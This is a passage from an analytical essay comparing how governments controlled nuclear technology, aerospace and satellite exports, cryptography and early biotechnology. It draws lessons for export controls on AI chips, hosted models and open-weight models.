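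These cases probably make the power look milder than it is. Officials have used it on other inventors, about whom much less is known. Secrecy News reported that a Department of Energy official remembered at least one other classification of private work, on a different laser enrichment method. The same report describes a 1972 notice telling anyone who had demonstrated a new way of separating isotopes to inform the AEC, which would give instructions on secrecy. Anyone who abandoned a project after receiving those instructions would have had little reason to publicise it.

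The legal basis for this power is also uncertain. When the magazine *The Progressive* tried to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, the government won a preliminary injunction, but others published the information before an appeal court could rule. Secrecy News wrote in 2001 that no court had tested whether such controls on private information are constitutional. Developers who depended on the government for licences, contracts or fuel had good reasons not to challenge the controls in court.

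### Did the monopoly slow down civilian nuclear power?

Critics of the AEC say its monopoly held back nuclear electricity. Their argument is strongest for 1946 to 1954, when companies could not own a power reactor and had little reason to invest in inventions they could neither patent nor discuss. Atomic Insights adds that the government spent only a tiny part of its atomic budget on power in those years, so it kept others out of a field it was mostly neglecting.

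*History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation* (2023), an opinion piece in The Hill, applies the charge to the Commission's entire history. James Erwin, who wrote it, works for Americans for Tax Reform, which campaigns for smaller government. He argues that the AEC put weapons ahead of cheap electricity and that its poor environmental record turned the public against nuclear energy. The second point doesn't depend on a monopoly, since a regulator can also lose public trust. Private firms could also own reactors, under licence, during the Commission's last twenty years, so the monopoly cannot explain everything that went wrong then.

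The opposing view is that firms would not build until the state took on some of the risk. The Price-Anderson Act is good evidence for this, because firms had been allowed to own reactors for three years before Congress had to cap their liability. KMS Fusion, which began with private investors and ended up on government contracts, is weaker evidence.

The enrichment episode supports both sides. A new gaseous diffusion plant would have cost about $1 billion, plus some $700 million for its power supply, and Abajian and Fishman thought investors would want long-term orders from power companies before committing that much. But the government had caused some of their other worries. Its existing plants might undercut a private one, and the AEC still classified detailed cost information, which made it hard to raise money or compare diffusion with centrifuges. The two men had an interest in blaming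 the government, though their complaint about secret costs seems fair.

State ownership in itself probably didn't slow civilian nuclear power in the US. France built its large reactor fleet mainly through a state-owned power company and gets roughly two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear energy. The French state wanted power stations, whereas the early AEC mostly wanted bombs. This suggests that a monopoly's effect on civilian use depends heavily on what the government wants the technology for.

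It may also be harder to end a monopoly than to create one. Congress took over the whole field with a single law in 1946. The government tried from 1971 to interest private firms in enrichment, but it was still running the plants 25 years later, at least partly because few companies wanted to take on the cost.

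## Why have aerospace firms stayed so closely tied to the state?

The US government has kept a great deal of influence over its aircraft and rocket makers, mostly as their customer, without ever taking them over. Many space companies began as military suppliers. In 1959 the six largest American missile makers were all established aircraft firms.

In Leung's chronology, military rivalry with the Soviet Union drove most space work from 1957 to 1991. Commercial markets grew quickly between 1992 and 2000. Since 2001, new companies such as SpaceX have challenged the old ones, and China has replaced the Soviet Union as the main rival.

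### AT&T and the first communications satellites

About 70% of the satellites launched during the Space Race were military, but companies paid for much of the early research on communications satellites. Leung reports that large telecommunications firms spent more on space research in 1959 than NASA, the civilian space agency founded a year earlier. This fits poorly with her model, in which the state funds the early work and firms arrive later.

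AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, applied in 1960 to launch an experimental satellite. Whalen, in *Communications Satellites*, writes that the request surprised the government, which had no policy for it. AT&T eventually wanted 50 to 100 satellites and about 25 ground stations, according to SpaceNews. It could afford the satellites but had no rocket. The launchers of the time were converted missiles, and the government controlled them. NASA agreed to launch AT&T's Telstar at the company's expense, and on July 10, 1962, Telstar became the first privately owned satellite in orbit.

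By then officials were trying to stop AT&T from dominating the business. President Eisenhower had endorsed private leadership in December 1960, but the Kennedy administration worried more about monopoly. AT&T was the only American company carrying international telephone calls, and it was willing to spend heavily. *Telstar*, an article on Space.com, recounts that NASA expected commercial satellites to be, in practice, AT&T's.

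Congress considered three bills. Senator Robert Kerr's bill would have given the satellites to the existing communications companies, and Senator Estes Kefauver's would have put them in public ownership. The administration's bill proposed a new private company under federal supervision. It became the Communications Satellite Act, which Kennedy signed seven weeks after Telstar's launch.

The new company, Comsat, was run for profit, and the government held no shares in it. But the president appointed three of its fifteen directors, and the State Department guided its dealings with other countries. Communications companies could own up to half of the shares. AT&T became the largest shareholder but did not control the company.

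AT&T also lost the first big contract when Comsat turned down its joint offer with RCA and chose a satellite from Hughes Aircraft. Hughes had developed the design partly with its own money. The satellite flew high enough to stay above one point on the equator, so a few could replace dozens in lower orbits. Comsat launched the first, Early Bird, in April 1965.

Comsat doesn't fit neatly on the control ladder. Congress created a statutory monopoly, which belongs near the top, and gave it to private shareholders. Congress took nobody's property, but it kept the company that had done most to open the market from owning it. The monopoly covered only international traffic, and Western Union launched the first American domestic communications satellite in 1974.

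The government also tried a monopoly on launches. The law made NASA's Space Shuttle the sole launcher of American civilian payloads, so private makers of older rockets began to wind down. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, NASA grounded the fleet. President Reagan ended the monopoly that December because the government needed the private rocket makers.

### Who may sell pictures from orbit?

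Detailed photographs from space began as a state secret. In August 1960 the CIA recovered its first satellite film of the Soviet Union, using a supposedly civilian mission as cover. Congress opened the field to companies in 1984 but required them to obtain a licence from the Commerce Department, and a 1992 law made licences easier to get. In 1994 the Clinton administration agreed to let American firms sell pictures sharp enough to show a car. French and Russian suppliers were already selling satellite images, so a ban would have given them much of the market.

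The licences came with a condition known as "shutter control", which let the government order a company to stop photographing an area, or stop selling pictures of it, when national security or foreign policy required it. A 1996 law also barred American companies from selling pictures of Israel more detailed than those available from other commercial sources.

When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the government's mapping agency paid about $2 million a month for exclusive rights to pictures of the country from Ikonos, then the leading commercial imaging satellite. The government could have used shutter control, but an order might have led news organisations to sue on free-speech grounds. The contract kept the pictures off the market too, and the company had no reason to object.

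The same agency became the imaging industry's most important customer. When budget cuts threatened the agency's contract with GeoEye in 2012, GeoEye agreed to merge with DigitalGlobe, its main American rival. In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's access to pictures from DigitalGlobe's successor, Maxar, by disabling Ukrainian accounts on a service it paid for. In both wars the government could get much of what it wanted as a buyer, without using its regulatory power to restrict pictures.

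### The fight over satellite exports

China offered cheap launches in the 1990s, and American satellite makers wanted to use them. This worried security officials because rockets that launch satellites have much in common with ballistic missiles. In 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square killings, Congress restricted the launch of American satellites on Chinese rockets but let the president grant waivers.

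Companies were quite successful at getting the rules relaxed. New sanctions in August 1993 held up several large contracts. After companies lobbied intensively, the Clinton administration granted exemptions by January 1994 and lifted the sanctions that October. In 1996 it moved the licensing of commercial communications satellites from the State Department, which controls arms exports, to the Commerce Department, which also promotes trade.

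The same year, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed. Engineers from the satellite makers Loral and Hughes helped investigate and shared their findings with China. In April 1998 the press reported that the Justice Department was examining whether sharing the findings had broken export law, since they might also help China improve its missiles.

Congress reacted within months. *Public Law 105-261*, the Strom Thurmond defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1999, declared that business interests "must not be placed above" national security. From March 1999, it put satellites back on the munitions list, the State Department's list of controlled military goods. It also took away the president's power to remove them, a restriction that applied to no other item on the list, according to the White House's *Release of National Security Report on Revising U.S. Export Controls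 on Satellites*.

Loral agreed in January 2002 to pay $20 million to settle, according to The Space Review, while the law firm Milbank puts the fine itself at $14 million. Hughes, whose satellite business Boeing had bought, settled for $32 million. Leung says the investigations had not produced conclusive evidence, and that the companies paid to protect their chances of getting future licences. Nuclear developers had a similar reason not to challenge secrecy rules in court.

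The new export controls cost American firms sales. They applied to allies as well as rivals, and to parts as ordinary as screws. In 2003, Telesat Canada bought satellites from a French company rather than risk delays with its usual American supplier. European manufacturers also began to sell satellites that had no American parts and so could be launched on Chinese rockets. By one estimate, American firms lost as much as $20 billion between 1999 and early 2013 because of the controls.

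Such estimates are hard to check. Leung reports that the American share of the world market for satellite components fell from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999, and treats this as evidence that the new rules did harm. But the rules took effect only in March 1999, so most of that fall probably had other causes. Demand for satellites also collapsed soon afterwards, and Loral blamed weak demand when it filed for bankruptcy in 2003. American firms clearly lost some orders because of the rules, but nobody can say exactly how many they would have lost anyway.

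By 2012 the Defense Department itself wanted looser rules. In a report with the State Department, it proposed moving most communications and imaging satellites back to the Commerce Department's list, while keeping classified and highly advanced equipment under military controls, according to Breaking Defense. Congress restored the president's authority in a law signed in January 2013, and the revised rules followed in 2014. The Commerce Department began publishing the results of its own survey of the industry in February 2014, more than a year after the law changed.

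The reversal helped companies sell to allies but did not reopen the Chinese market, over which the dispute had begun. Wolf (2014), in *Space Export Controls Update*, notes that the 2013 law banned exports of the newly released satellites to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism.

Leung counts the export dispute as a victory for the state over industry. It was also a victory for Congress over the White House, since the Reagan, Bush and Clinton administrations had all loosened the controls. Her model treats the state as one actor with stable goals, so it cannot predict which part of the government will prevail when the parts disagree.

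### The indispensable customer

Aerospace fits Leung's model the worst of her three cases. She found no public backlash against firms for selling to the government, no serious attempt to restrict researchers' knowledge and no ethical disputes between researchers and firms. Her finding about restrictions is doubtful, because she also reports that the 1999 rules treated academic research on satellites as munitions, but the other two findings fit the history better.

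She argues that aerospace companies stayed close to the government because they could rarely survive without it as a customer. Companies that depended on government contracts would build what the government asked for, so it did not need to build everything itself. Its research money also stayed important for longer than in the other cases, and firms that might have fought a new rule had to consider the contracts they could lose.

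Dependence on the government also made protest less effective. A company that sells phones to the public can lose customers by taking a military contract, but a missile maker's main customer is the military. Leung argues that people expected aerospace companies to serve the state and didn't blame them for it. Most aerospace researchers worked for the government or its contractors, so there was no large independent group to organise opposition.

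Calling public protest "irrelevant" slightly understates its effect. In 1969 students and staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology protested against missile work at a university laboratory that had also designed the guidance system for the Apollo Moon landings. The protest led the university to separate from the laboratory in 1973, but the laboratory continued its military work for the government.

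General Electric was more exposed to protest because it sold household appliances as well as military equipment. Campaigners against nuclear weapons began a consumer boycott of the company in 1986, and it sold its aerospace division in 1993. The campaigners claimed success, although the end of the Cold War had also made the business less attractive. A company with many civilian customers has more to fear from protest, so the aerospace industry's relative safety from it may not extend to firms that sell mainly to the public.

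### Does the finding hold for SpaceX?

Like the older firms, SpaceX relied on the government from the start. The Pentagon, through DARPA, backed its first rocket, and a NASA programme to deliver cargo to the International Space Station kept the young company stable. In 2014 SpaceX sued the Air Force for the right to sell it launches, challenging a plan to buy them from United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin that then had almost all of the military's launch business. SpaceX dropped the case in early 2015, and a few months later the Air Force certified its Falcon 9 rocket for military launches.

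SpaceX is now much less dependent on government money. Its 2025 revenue was about $18.7 billion, and one-fifth of it came from the US government, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). Starlink, its satellite internet service, brought in more than two-thirds of revenue, Fortune (2026) reported. Losing a fifth of its revenue would still hurt, particularly because the company as a whole was losing money. But Leung's 2019 statement that even the newer space firms relied on government contracts no longer describes SpaceX very well.

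Meanwhile, the government has come to depend on SpaceX. In April 2025 the Pentagon awarded launch contracts worth $13.5 billion to three companies. SpaceX would get the vast majority of the first year's missions, according to *SpaceX, ULA, Blue Origin clinch $13.5 billion-dollar Pentagon launch contracts*, a Reuters story published by Fidelity. SpaceX was also carrying NASA's astronauts to the space station and had helped an intelligence agency build a network of more than 200 satellites.

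Officials found out how much they needed SpaceX when President Trump fell out with Elon Musk, its chief executive, in June 2025. Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the Dragon spacecraft that carried the astronauts, then withdrew the threat within hours.

The White House told the Defense Department and NASA to examine SpaceX's contracts, worth about $22 billion, and prepare for possible retaliation, according to The Japan Times. On June 9 a federal procurement official asked agencies for "scorecards" on each contract, including whether another company could do the work (*Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut*, 2025). Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) reported that officials found most of the contracts essential to the Defense Department and NASA. These accounts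 rely on unnamed sources, but the government's later purchases are consistent with them.

In May 2026 the Space Force awarded SpaceX a $2.3 billion contract for a military communications network and a $4.2 billion contract for satellites that track missiles and aircraft. Hindustan Times' *How SpaceX Became Embedded in America's War Machine*, a Wall Street Journal report, says the government had issued a request in February that closely matched what SpaceX could offer. *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms in congress* (Novelly, 2026) reports that by November Congress was considering an inquiry into how the military had become so reliant on the company.

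Leung's finding therefore needs qualifying, because a large customer has power over a supplier only if it can buy from someone else. In the 1960s the government could choose among several rocket makers, but by 2014 it had few alternatives to United Launch Alliance, and in 2025 it had few to SpaceX. Depending on SpaceX also means depending more on one person, since Musk was due to control 85% of the votes after the company sold shares to the public.

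The government still has powers over SpaceX that do not depend on its contracts. SpaceX needs federal licences to launch rockets and use radio frequencies, and it cannot export most of its technology freely. Officials could refuse a licence even though they cannot easily cancel a contract. But grounding SpaceX's rockets would also leave the government's own satellites without a launcher, so officials can use this power much more easily to back small demands than large ones.

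### Britain chose ownership

The British government was also its aircraft industry's most important customer, and it took much more control. In 1965 an official committee under Lord Plowden recommended that the state buy a stake in the main aircraft makers, partly because public money paid for so much of their work. A Labour government went further with the Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Act of 1977, which nationalised four aircraft and missile companies. The government combined them into British Aerospace. Some former owners challenged the compensation as far too low, but the European Court of Human Rights ruled against them in 1986.

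State ownership didn't last long. Margaret Thatcher's government sold just over half of British Aerospace in 1981 and the rest in 1985. It kept one special share, which protected limits on foreign ownership. British Aerospace was much easier to privatise than American uranium enrichment, probably because it was already a working business that sold to airlines and foreign governments.

Both Labour and Conservative governments used nationalisation. When the engine maker Rolls-Royce collapsed in 1971, a Conservative government nationalised its aircraft engine business. The collapse also threatened Lockheed, whose new airliner needed the engines, so Congress guaranteed $250 million of loans to Lockheed. Both governments thought the companies too important to lose, but Britain took ownership while the US took on financial risk. An industry's dependence on the state therefore does not determine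 which form of control a government will choose.

Ownership can give politicians a say in business decisions, but they don't always need shares to have one. R Street, a think tank that opposes government stakes in companies, says the French and German leaders negotiated over job cuts at the partly state-owned Airbus after production of its A380 airliner fell badly behind in 2006. In the US, the Trump administration proposed phasing out the Space Launch System, a Moon rocket built largely by privately owned Boeing. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, where many people work on NASA's Moon programme, led a successful push to restore about $6.7 billion.

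## Why did the US government lose control of cryptography?

Until the 1970s the US government had a near-monopoly on cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, employed most of the country's experts and kept their work secret. By 2000 American companies could sell strong encryption in most of the world, and anyone with an internet connection could download it for free. The NSA's monopoly lasted only until others did the same work, because no law had established it, unlike the government's monopoly on nuclear technology.

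Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. Each user gives out one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps a second key private to decrypt it. Strangers could now communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key, so an agency whose job was to intercept and read messages had to expect many more that it couldn't decrypt.

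British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography several years before Diffie and Hellman did, and kept it secret until 1997. The secrecy achieved little, because Diffie and Hellman needed no stolen documents, rare materials or large machines to discover it themselves.

### Standards, patents and papers

The NSA first tried to influence private encryption through a technical standard. In the mid-1970s the National Bureau of Standards wanted a single encryption method that federal agencies and companies could both use for unclassified information, and IBM offered one called Lucifer. At the NSA's urging, IBM cut the key length from 128 bits to 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so trying them all became 2^72 times easier. The remaining 2^56 keys, about 72 quadrillion, were too many for most attackers to try in 1977, but perhaps not for the NSA.

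Outside cryptographers also suspected the NSA of sabotaging the cipher's internal tables, but the tables turned out to protect against a form of attack that IBM and the NSA knew about and had kept secret. The cryptographers' concern about the key proved correct. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a key in under three days.

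The bureau adopted the cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and it soon became more popular than the NSA wanted. In the 1980s the agency proposed replacing it with secret algorithms sealed inside tamper-proof chips, which only approved organisations could use. Banks had already spent heavily on DES, and many in industry suspected that the NSA could read anything the new chips encrypted. The bureau renewed the standard in 1988 over the NSA's objections.

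Academic researchers were harder to influence. In 1977 the NSA told the National Science Foundation that federal law gave it exclusive control over cryptography research. When an official there challenged this, the NSA settled for reviewing grant applications. That July an NSA employee warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at its October conference might break federal rules on exporting weapons technology. The conference went ahead, and several universities backed their professors.

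In 1978 the NSA used the Invention Secrecy Act to have secrecy orders imposed on patent applications from George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, and Carl Nicolai, a freelance inventor. Davida went public, and his chancellor accused the agency of obstructing academic freedom. The press took up Nicolai's case too, and the NSA withdrew both orders. Davida had less to lose by fighting than most nuclear developers, whose businesses depended on the government.

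Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, argued in 1979 that cryptography should be secret from the moment it is created, like nuclear weapons data. Congress never passed such a law, and Inman had to settle for a voluntary scheme. In 1981 a panel of the American Council on Education rejected mandatory limits but invited researchers to show the NSA their papers before publication. Many did, and the agency reportedly suggested changes to fewer than 10% of them.

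The scheme worked while the NSA asked for little. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox to suppress a paper by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox scientist, and the company agreed. But a reviewer who objected to the suppression passed the paper on, it appeared on the internet, and the NSA dropped its request.

### Encryption as a weapon

Export rules gave the government much more power. The State Department's munitions list covered encryption, so companies needed permission to sell it abroad. They often could not find out why officials had refused, and they had no right of appeal. By the early 1990s the government would readily approve mass-market products only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. DES used 56-bit keys, which gave an attacker 65,536 times as many possible keys to try as a 40-bit limit did.

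Export controls put no limit on encryption inside the US, but they weakened it. Many companies didn't want to pay for two versions of a product, so they sold the weaker, exportable version to everyone. A National Research Council committee concluded in 1996 that the controls had made many products on the American market less secure.

Foreign companies could sell strong encryption that American companies were not allowed to export. In the early 1990s the Software Publishers Association, a trade group that opposed the export controls, counted 210 encryption products made abroad and 288 made in the US. Some American companies, including Sun Microsystems, reportedly started to supply strong encryption through foreign subsidiaries.

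**The Clipper chip.** In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered companies strong encryption, with easier export rules, if the government held a spare key. The Clipper chip, designed for telephones, used a secret NSA algorithm. Two federal agencies would each keep half of every chip's key and release the halves to investigators with legal authority. The scheme was voluntary, and the Justice Department tried to create a market for it by agreeing to buy 9,000 devices from AT&T.

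All but two of the 320 public comments on the proposal were hostile, and the critics included the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Companies doubted that any foreign customer would buy a telephone whose keys the US government held.

The Clipper chip's design was also flawed. Each encrypted call began with a block of data that let investigators identify the chip and recover the key, and the receiving chip used a 16-bit number to check that the block was genuine. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could generate random blocks until one passed the check, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would then go through, but investigators could not decrypt it. Apart from the Justice Department's order, fewer than 8,000 Clipper devices were sold. A second plan in 1996 would have left the keys with private companies instead of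 the government, but industry rejected that too.

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a freelance programmer who expected the government to tighten its rules, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). By 1992 volunteers abroad, including in Amsterdam and Auckland, were helping him improve it. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether its spread abroad was an illegal arms export, and dropped the case in 1996. A conviction would have punished Zimmermann without recovering any of the copies. The export rules also didn't cover printed books, so in 1997 PGP's supporters shipped its source code to Europe on paper and scanned it back into a computer.

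Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but officials told him he would need an export licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the government could not require permission before people spoke. A district court agreed, and so did a panel of the federal appeals court in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules before they did.

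The government loosened its controls on encryption exports in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control, and let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to add a way for investigators to recover keys. In September 1998 it loosened the rules again and dropped the key-recovery condition. From January 2000, companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review.

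### Why the controls failed

Encryption software was hard to control because it was almost free to copy. Nuclear inspectors can do a useful job even if they miss a few grams of uranium, but a single copy of PGP on a foreign server could supply any number of users. Knowledge of cryptography spread just as easily, through conferences, journals and university courses, and the NSA usually heard about a discovery only when the researchers were about to publish it. The agency could sometimes delay a paper, but it could do little to stop other people from making the same discovery.

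Commercial pressure, as well as copying, led the government to give up controlling commercial exports. Unlike Zimmermann, who gave his program away, Microsoft and Sun had sales to protect. Their complaints were persuasive because foreign competitors also sold encryption, which made it hard to claim that a ban kept it from America's enemies. The government also had much less power over encryption companies than it had over rocket makers, because federal agencies accounted for a shrinking share of the encryption market.

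Court rulings that code is free speech probably mattered less than is usually claimed. *Bernstein* threatened the controls on published source code, but the most important ruling in the case came in 1999, after the government had been retreating for almost three years, and the court later withdrew it and never reinstated it. Another federal appeals court ruled in April 2000 that the Constitution protects source code as speech, but the government had lifted the main export restrictions by then.

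The government was also divided. In the satellite dispute, Congress had tightened the export rules against the wishes of the White House. With encryption, members of Congress such as Representative Maria Cantwell introduced bills to loosen the rules, and the White House resisted. Leung's model predicts growing conflict between the state and firms over exports, which happened in both cases, but it doesn't explain why the firms lost one dispute and won the other. The main reason may be that a satellite is much easier to stop at the border than encryption software.

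The export controls had some effect. The FBI said they might well have slowed the spread of encryption, and the NSA probably read a good deal of weakly protected traffic in the meantime. If the aim was delay, the government may have gained a decade. Most of the harm was to American companies and to everyone who used their weaker products.

### Getting access without controlling the technology

After 2000 the NSA mostly stopped trying to keep strong encryption off the market. It even became a customer, paying the Canadian company Certicom $25 million to license patents for products that protect national security information. In 2003 it approved a public cipher, designed by two Belgians, for classified use.

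In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showed that the agency had also been secretly bypassing encryption. It had influenced standards, hacked into networks and obtained data through companies. One of its targets was the random number generator, the part of an encryption system that produces the keys. Anyone who can predict its output can work out the keys without breaking the cipher.

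The NSA promoted a random number generator for use in encryption. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers warned that it might contain a backdoor. Reuters reported in 2013 that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

The companies in the leaked documents behaved very differently. Telecommunications companies rarely challenged the NSA's requests, and some gave it access to their undersea cables. Yahoo joined a surveillance programme only after the government reportedly threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The NSA tapped the links between Google's data centres, and Google responded by encrypting them. Companies with well-known consumer brands had the most to lose, and in 2014 Apple and Google announced that their phones would encrypt data by default.

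The best-known confrontation between the government and a technology company over encryption followed the December 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California, in which a couple killed 14 people. The FBI had one attacker's iPhone but could not unlock it. A court ordered Apple to write software that would disable some of the phone's protections. Apple refused, and more than 40 technology companies supported it in court. The FBI withdrew in March 2016, saying it had found another way to unlock the phone, so the case never established whether a court could compel a company to write such software. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had not fully explored its own technical options before going to court.

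Britain has gone further. Under its Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a "technical capability notice", which can require the company to remove encryption it has applied. Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* explains that a judicial commissioner must approve the notice, which doesn't itself authorise surveillance. In late 2024 the Home Office reportedly gave Apple a notice about Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature of iCloud, Apple's online storage service. When a customer turns it on, Apple no longer holds a key, so it cannot decrypt the data even if it receives a warrant.

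IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* reports that Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users in February 2025 and said it would never build a backdoor. Without the feature, Apple keeps the keys to customers' backups and can hand over data in response to a valid legal request. Apple's refusal therefore still gave the British government some of what it wanted.

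The first notice reportedly also covered users outside Britain. The US government, which had once wanted a spare key to every Clipper telephone, objected to a foreign government having access to Americans' data. Singh's *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access* reports that Britain dropped that demand in 2025 and later issued a notice limited to British users, which Apple challenged in the summer of 2026.

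The Home Office repeatedly refused to say whether such a notice existed. Later in 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected the Home Office's claim that confirming this would harm national security, and confirmed that Apple had received one, as The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data* reported. The order still stands. A final hearing is expected in 2027, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

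A British user can still encrypt a file with free software before uploading it, and the Home Office can do little to prevent this. But most people rely on the encryption their phone provides, and one company decides what that encryption is. With PGP, the NSA had no such company to pressure.

### Does AI resemble cryptography?

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) suggested that governments might try to control AI much as they had tried to control cryptography. Both consist of algorithms rather than physical objects, run on general-purpose hardware, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. The report, one of whose writers worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned that this approach should be avoided or at least taken very cautiously.

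The comparison with cryptography works well for a trained model once its weights have been published. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are stored in a file that anyone can copy. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion of these numbers. If each takes half a byte, the file is about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a cheap hard drive. A government can't use export rules to recall a file like that, and having the weights makes it much easier to remove a model's safeguards.

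Running the model is harder. PGP worked on an ordinary home computer, but a model of this size needs far more fast memory than a home computer has. People can rent suitable machines, so the memory requirement is a bigger obstacle for amateurs than for a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group.

The claim about general-purpose hardware is now much weaker for training the most capable models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft article on export controls and national AI capability, puts the cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3–5 billion and its power needs at roughly 130–180 megawatts. The US and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. By contrast, a 2016 survey found encryption products from 55 countries. A government that wants to stop a company from training a frontier model can look for large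 buildings, power lines and chip shipments. Brundage and colleagues had themselves suggested monitoring computing hardware as a possible safeguard.

Control over chips delays the spread of AI abilities, and the length of the delay depends on how fast training gets cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which would reduce it by a factor of about 23 over three years. If a dangerous ability first appeared in a model that cost $1 billion to train, somebody else could reproduce it three years later for around $44 million, even if chips became no cheaper. This assumes that the past trend continues and applies to the ability in question, neither of which is certain. It also assumes that nobody publishes or steals the original model, since a copy would then cost almost nothing.

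Companies can also keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it, as most leading American laboratories do. Customers needed their own copy of an encryption program to use it, but they can use a hosted model without ever receiving the file, so officials can give orders to the company that runs it. The US government did this in June 2026, when it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

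Hosted AI is therefore closer to iCloud than to PGP, while open-weight AI is closer to PGP. Leung's forecast that export controls on AI would work poorly seems much more likely to hold for published models than for chips or hosted services. A hosted model can become more like PGP overnight if its owner releases the weights or someone steals them, and a government cannot reverse either.

The legal position on model weights is less clear. Bernstein's lawyers could argue that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read a trillion weights that way, so a court might give them less protection. Papers that explain how to train a model are much more like the papers the NSA failed to stop.

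## Why did state control of biotechnology come late and stay partial?

The US government paid for most early biotechnology research but made little attempt to direct it. In the 1970s, scientists themselves proposed the first restrictions, and federal officials made these conditions of research grants. Private companies were free to ignore them. Tougher security laws followed the anthrax attacks of 2001. Even in 2026, the main federal limits on dangerous experiments applied only to people and institutions that took federal money.

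### The weapons programme ended first

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to join pieces of DNA from different sources and copy them inside a bacterium. This technique, called recombinant DNA, made genetic engineering possible. The US armed forces might once have taken a close interest in it, but President Nixon had renounced offensive biological weapons in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

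Biotechnology therefore had no agency like the Atomic Energy Commission or the NSA, which had secrets to protect and a reason to keep private developers out. The main federal agency involved was the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research and wanted scientists to publish.

Leung gives the treaty much of the credit for keeping military interest low. Nixon's decision probably mattered more, since it came over two years before the treaty opened for signature. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly built a huge weapons programme. The US military later returned to the field as a funder, and by 2014 the Pentagon provided about two-thirds of federal money for synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms. But by then universities and companies had been running the field for decades.

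### Scientists write the first rules

Some biologists worried that an engineered microbe might escape and cause disease. In 1974 a group of them called for a voluntary pause in the riskiest recombinant DNA experiments. In February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar, in California, with some lawyers, officials and journalists, and agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume.

The rules matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed laboratories, and others were biological. The federal version of the rules required weakened strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory (Environmental Law Reporter, 1977). The Asilomar meeting dealt with accidents and left deliberate misuse off the agenda.

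Many of the scientists also hoped that regulating themselves would persuade Congress not to regulate them. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy "in private", according to *Germ Line Gene Editing*, a law-journal article. His 1975 bill to set up a commission on new scientific discoveries failed.

In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines based on the Asilomar rules. They applied only to research that NIH supported, though other federal agencies later agreed to impose them on their own grant holders. The guidelines were not law, but an agency could enforce them against anyone it funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, thought the field needed no new oversight beyond the agency's expert committee. He opened the committee's deliberations to the public, partly to avoid charges of secrecy (National Library of Medicine, *The Controversy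 over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*).

### Why Congress left companies out

Critics noticed at once that a researcher could escape the guidelines by taking private money instead of a grant, as The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* pointed out in 1978. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies had reviewed the existing safety laws and agreed that a new one was necessary. The Environmental Law Reporter described a near consensus that year that some federal law would come, and Time's *Doomsday* predicted that it would cover industry laboratories. None of the sixteen bills that Leung counts passed.

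Few people disagreed about the safety standards themselves, which almost everyone expected to be the NIH guidelines. But the bills' many administrative details gave opponents plenty to argue about. People also disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local ones. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had persuaded Harvard and MIT to suspend some experiments, then passed an ordinance in February 1977 that was slightly stricter than the guidelines. Some supporters of federal legislation wanted to prevent rules from varying from place to place, while others wanted cities to be free to set stricter ones.

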